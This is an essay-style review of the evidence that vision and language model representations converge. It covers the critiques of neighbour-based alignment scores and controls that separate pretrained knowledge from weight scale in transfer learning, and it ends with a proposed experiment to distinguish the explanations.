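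The argument that representations converge across modalities requires each event to produce exactly one observation in each modality, and each observation to come from exactly one event. Real data break that condition. Huh and colleagues give two examples: words may not convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and a belief in freedom of speech is hard to photograph. They expect missing information to limit the agreement between modalities, but leave open whether that limit matters in practice.

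Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images and measured how many of each image's ten nearest neighbours were also neighbours of its caption. The score rose with the language model's ability but reached only 0.16, an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, against about 0.1 shared neighbours expected by chance. They left open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

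### What the critics found

Koepke and colleagues argued that 1,024 items are too few to test whether vision and language models agree in fine detail. A small collection may contain only one other car for a picture of a car to match, so that car is the nearest neighbour in both models. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it may be a caption about the same make.

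Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, and the cross-modal ten-neighbour score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Some drop is inevitable, because picking the same ten items out of 15 million is much harder. But pairs of models trained on the same modality kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in similarly enlarged collections. When they instead compared the nearest 1% of the collection, the cross-modal score stayed stable, so models of different modalities agree mostly on broad groups.

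They also tested the upward trend by fitting a line to the language models in the original study and using it to predict the agreement of newer ones. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line's predictions were worse than guessing the newer models' average. On two measures closer to plain language modelling, the trend partly continued, explaining 30% and 49% of the variation among newer models. Agreement with sound recordings did not rise with language ability, though the audio captions were terse.

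Agreement also fell when each image had up to 11 captions, or each caption up to 12 images. Koepke and colleagues treat this as a limit of the measuring method. If a picture's nearest neighbour is another picture with the same caption, there is no matching neighbour in the language model, even if the two models represent the scene similarly. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also studied images with several captions, but compared how well the captions fit, and found that alignment between vision and language models followed human preferences.

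Short captions leave out much of a picture, so Koepke and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet photographs with descriptions of up to 500 words. Agreement improved with length up to about 100 to 250 words, then levelled off. Vision and language models reached 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models on a measure that ranks every pair of items by distance, and 83–92% on one that gives more weight to the main directions of variation. Koepke and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to fine structure, but their ratios don't fit this explanation neatly. Within single classes, cross-modal agreement was 77–85% of the vision-only level, about the same share as for the layout of the classes themselves.

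### Corrections and a reply

Model size can inflate these scores, because researchers usually report the best match over all pairs of layers. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 40 have 960 such pairs, and the highest score among them will be fairly high even if none reflects a real similarity. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling which caption belonged to which image, recomputing the best score many times, and counting only what exceeded the shuffled results. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes the local agreement that remained after this correction as agreement about which items are neighbours, not how far apart they are.

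You and colleagues then tested whether the difference lay between local and global structure or between neighbours and distances. For a global measure, they linked all items into one tree with the smallest possible total length and counted the links two models' trees shared. After the same correction, this overlap also generally rose with model capacity. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to match, the rise flattened.

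Both halves of that result need qualifying. The shortest tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree's total, so the "global" measure is partly local. The distance requirement is also severe at its stricter settings. Two distances that differ by 10% keep about 91% of their credit at the loosest setting but less than 0.01% at the middle one. Almost any two different networks would score close to zero at that setting, so a trend could hardly show.

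In reply to the critics, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) argued in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that caption quality explains the missing trend. They compared 21 language models with a vision model, DINOv3, and measured how closely the language models' agreement with DINOv3 correlated with their scores on MMLU, the four-choice exam.

| Captions | Correlation with exam score |
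|---|---|
| CC3M, short and machine-written | 0.26 |
| Wikipedia, short and noisy | 0.46 |
| DOCCI, long and written by people | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, cut to 10% of their length | 0.59 |

The result for shortened captions suggests that accuracy matters more than length. The correlation was 0.73 with a test of school science but was not significant with a test of mathematical word problems, which depend less on knowledge of the visible world.

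This is a reasonable answer on captions, but it does not overturn the critique. The 21 models include both old and new ones, and a correlation over all of them can be positive even if the trend has levelled off among the newest. Koepke and colleagues tested the new models separately. Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, the setting in which the critics agree that broad categories match. Even with good captions, agreement reached only a little over 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same modality. Partial convergence on broad categories fits all of these results, unlike a single shared representation.

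### Why similar arrangements don't show useful transfer

Applying the same rotation to every vector a vision model produces leaves the distances between them unchanged, so the rotated model agrees perfectly with the original by any nearest-neighbour measure. But a classifier trained on the original vectors would fail on the rotated ones until someone undid the rotation. Neighbour scores therefore ignore details that determine whether one network's layers can use another's output, and they are even weaker evidence about whether copying weights would work.

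Herbst and colleagues found, for example, that a vision model and a language model trained separately agreed more than CLIP's image and text encoders did. Yet CLIP can match a picture to its caption directly, while the separate models need another layer to connect them. Huh and colleagues cite studies in which a single linear layer was enough to join a vision model to a language model, which is better evidence of usable similarity than a neighbour score.

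High agreement can also mean that there is nothing left to transfer. The models in these comparisons have finished training on enormous amounts of data from their own modality. If a vision model would learn the same arrangement from pictures alone, adding text can reduce the number of pictures it needs but cannot improve the final result. In Gupta and colleagues' theory, the second modality helps most where the first lacks information, which is where the two representations should differ.

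Huh and colleagues predict from their hypothesis that the best language model should be trained on images as well as text. They cite an OpenAI report that images improved text performance. Meta's experiments with controlled data mixtures showed little such benefit, and none from photographs.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more basic objection from the philosophy of mind. It argues that measures of correlation can't settle what a representation is about, and that some of the reported alignment may be spurious. It recommends analysing what a network can do with its representations. Transfer experiments are one way to do that.

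### Controls that keep the numbers and discard the knowledge

The optimisation account is the easiest to test, because an experimenter can build weights that have the statistics of a pretrained network but none of its knowledge. Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) did this in *Transfusion*, a study of networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on medical images. For each layer, they drew new random weights with the same mean and variance as the pretrained ones. The table shows how well ResNet-50, a standard image network, then detected diabetic eye disease, measured by AUC in per cent.

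| Training images | Default random weights | Matched mean and variance | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| 50,000 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| 100,000 | 95.9 | 95.8 | 96.0 |

With 10,000 images, matched random weights recovered about three-quarters of the gain from pretraining. With 100,000, pretraining hardly helped. Networks with matched weights also learned much faster than those with default weights. Raghu and colleagues then shuffled the pretrained weights within the network, which keeps their values but destroys their patterns. Networks with shuffled weights learned about as fast as those with matched weights, so keeping the exact distribution of values did not speed up learning beyond what matching its mean and variance achieved.

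Some learned structure did help. Copying only the first layer gave the largest single saving in training time. That layer holds edge detectors, small striped patterns that respond to lines at a particular angle. When Raghu and colleagues replaced it with stripes computed from a formula, the network did just as well. This structure is more than scale, but it doesn't depend on having seen any particular object.

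Part of the apparent gain from pretraining also came from using a network too large for the task. With 5,000 images, pretraining added 2.4 points to ResNet-50 but only 0.3 to a network about a third of its size. Without pretraining, the smaller network beat ResNet-50 by 1.4 points.

Later work confirms that the scale of pretrained weights can mislead. *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026) pretrained image networks on meaningless labels and found that the weights in their fully connected layers had grown more than tenfold. It shrank the transferred weights back to their starting size before measuring transfer, and recommended that all transfer experiments account for scale. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) included a similar rescaling and a stricter control that used random filters matching how the pretrained weights vary together.

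Scale is only part of the explanation, however. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) shuffled the weights of image networks within each layer after 500 or 2,000 training steps, and the networks did no better than from their original random start. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) scrambled blocks of the input images to separate the effects of reused features and low-level statistics of the data, and found that both contribute to the gain.

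*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compared how well a layer's input can be reconstructed from its output in pretrained and random networks. It copied one property of the pretrained weights at a time onto the random networks, such as how often neurons stay inactive or which directions the weights favour. No single property explained the difference across models, and for some layers the best one explained only 32% of it. However, reconstructing a layer's input is not the same as performing well on a new task.

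### Skills without subject matter

The controls above all used image networks. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran them on small transformers in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*. They pretrained each transformer on strings generated by a simple rule. Some strings were nested brackets, and others required the network to repeat its input or drop duplicates. They then fine-tuned the networks on tasks such as recalling an item from a long sequence, adding numbers, sorting and predicting ordinary text.

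Strings generated by rules describe nothing in the world, so any gain from pretraining on them cannot come from knowledge of the world. Pretraining with well-chosen rules still gave large gains over random weights on every task, and on multiplication it beat pretraining on web text. Shuffling the weights within each layer removed much of the benefit on recall and addition, but part of it remained on sorting and language modelling. Shinnick and colleagues conclude that better weight magnitudes cannot explain the improvements. Their results support this for recall and addition, but only partly for sorting and language modelling.

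On the recall task, the benefit of pretraining came from the attention layers. A network pretrained to repeat its input got 18.8% right when the experimenters transferred all its weights, and 99.0% when they transferred only its attention layers. A network that has learned to copy can presumably reuse that skill to look things up. The remaining layers had adapted to the pretraining strings, and transferring them lowered accuracy.

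The three accounts don't quite cover this kind of transfer. The weights carry a learned procedure, not just a convenient scale, but the two tasks need not be about the same things. This could explain why a language model learns to forecast quickly, since copying and detecting repeats help with both text and time series. Roger and colleagues similarly propose that what transfers is "not semantic knowledge, but representational geometry". Their language model had an orderly response to sine waves before any fine-tuning, while the random network developed one only after about 300 steps. Better-scaled starting weights could also produce this difference, as they could the agreement among the language model's gradients.

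### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experimenter could test all of this with a single small transformer by pretraining three copies for the same number of tokens: one on text about the subject of the target data, one on text about something else, and one on rule-generated strings. If the target were bird photographs, the first two copies might train on descriptions of birds and of machines. The experimenter would then have seven starting points: the intact weights of each copy, the same weights shuffled within each layer, and random weights with a tuned scale and learning rate.

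| Comparison | Shared causes | Converging representations | Easier optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on birds against text on machines | birds help more | both help if the models are good enough | no difference |
| Intact against shuffled weights | shuffling removes the gain | shuffling removes the gain | shuffled weights keep most of it |
| More photographs, trained until progress stops | gain shrinks | gain shrinks | only speed differs |
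| Source models that agree more with a vision model | no clear prediction | larger gain | no relation |

The comparison in the last row needs several source models of equal size that differ in how closely their neighbours match a vision model's. Only this comparison tests convergence separately from shared causes. The rule-generated strings are needed because shuffling destroys both useful procedures and knowledge, so it can't show which one was transferred. If the strings help as much as text about birds, and shuffling removes both gains, the network has transferred a procedure.

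Fine-tuning from seven starting points on four different numbers of photographs, with three random seeds each, takes 84 runs, which is feasible for a network the size of Pangaea. Earlier studies cover parts of this design. Lu and colleagues compared language weights with random weights of the same scale, but did not vary the subject of the text. Gupta and colleagues varied the subject, but used encoders that were already trained and did not test shuffled weights. No published study appears to have made both comparisons with one network.
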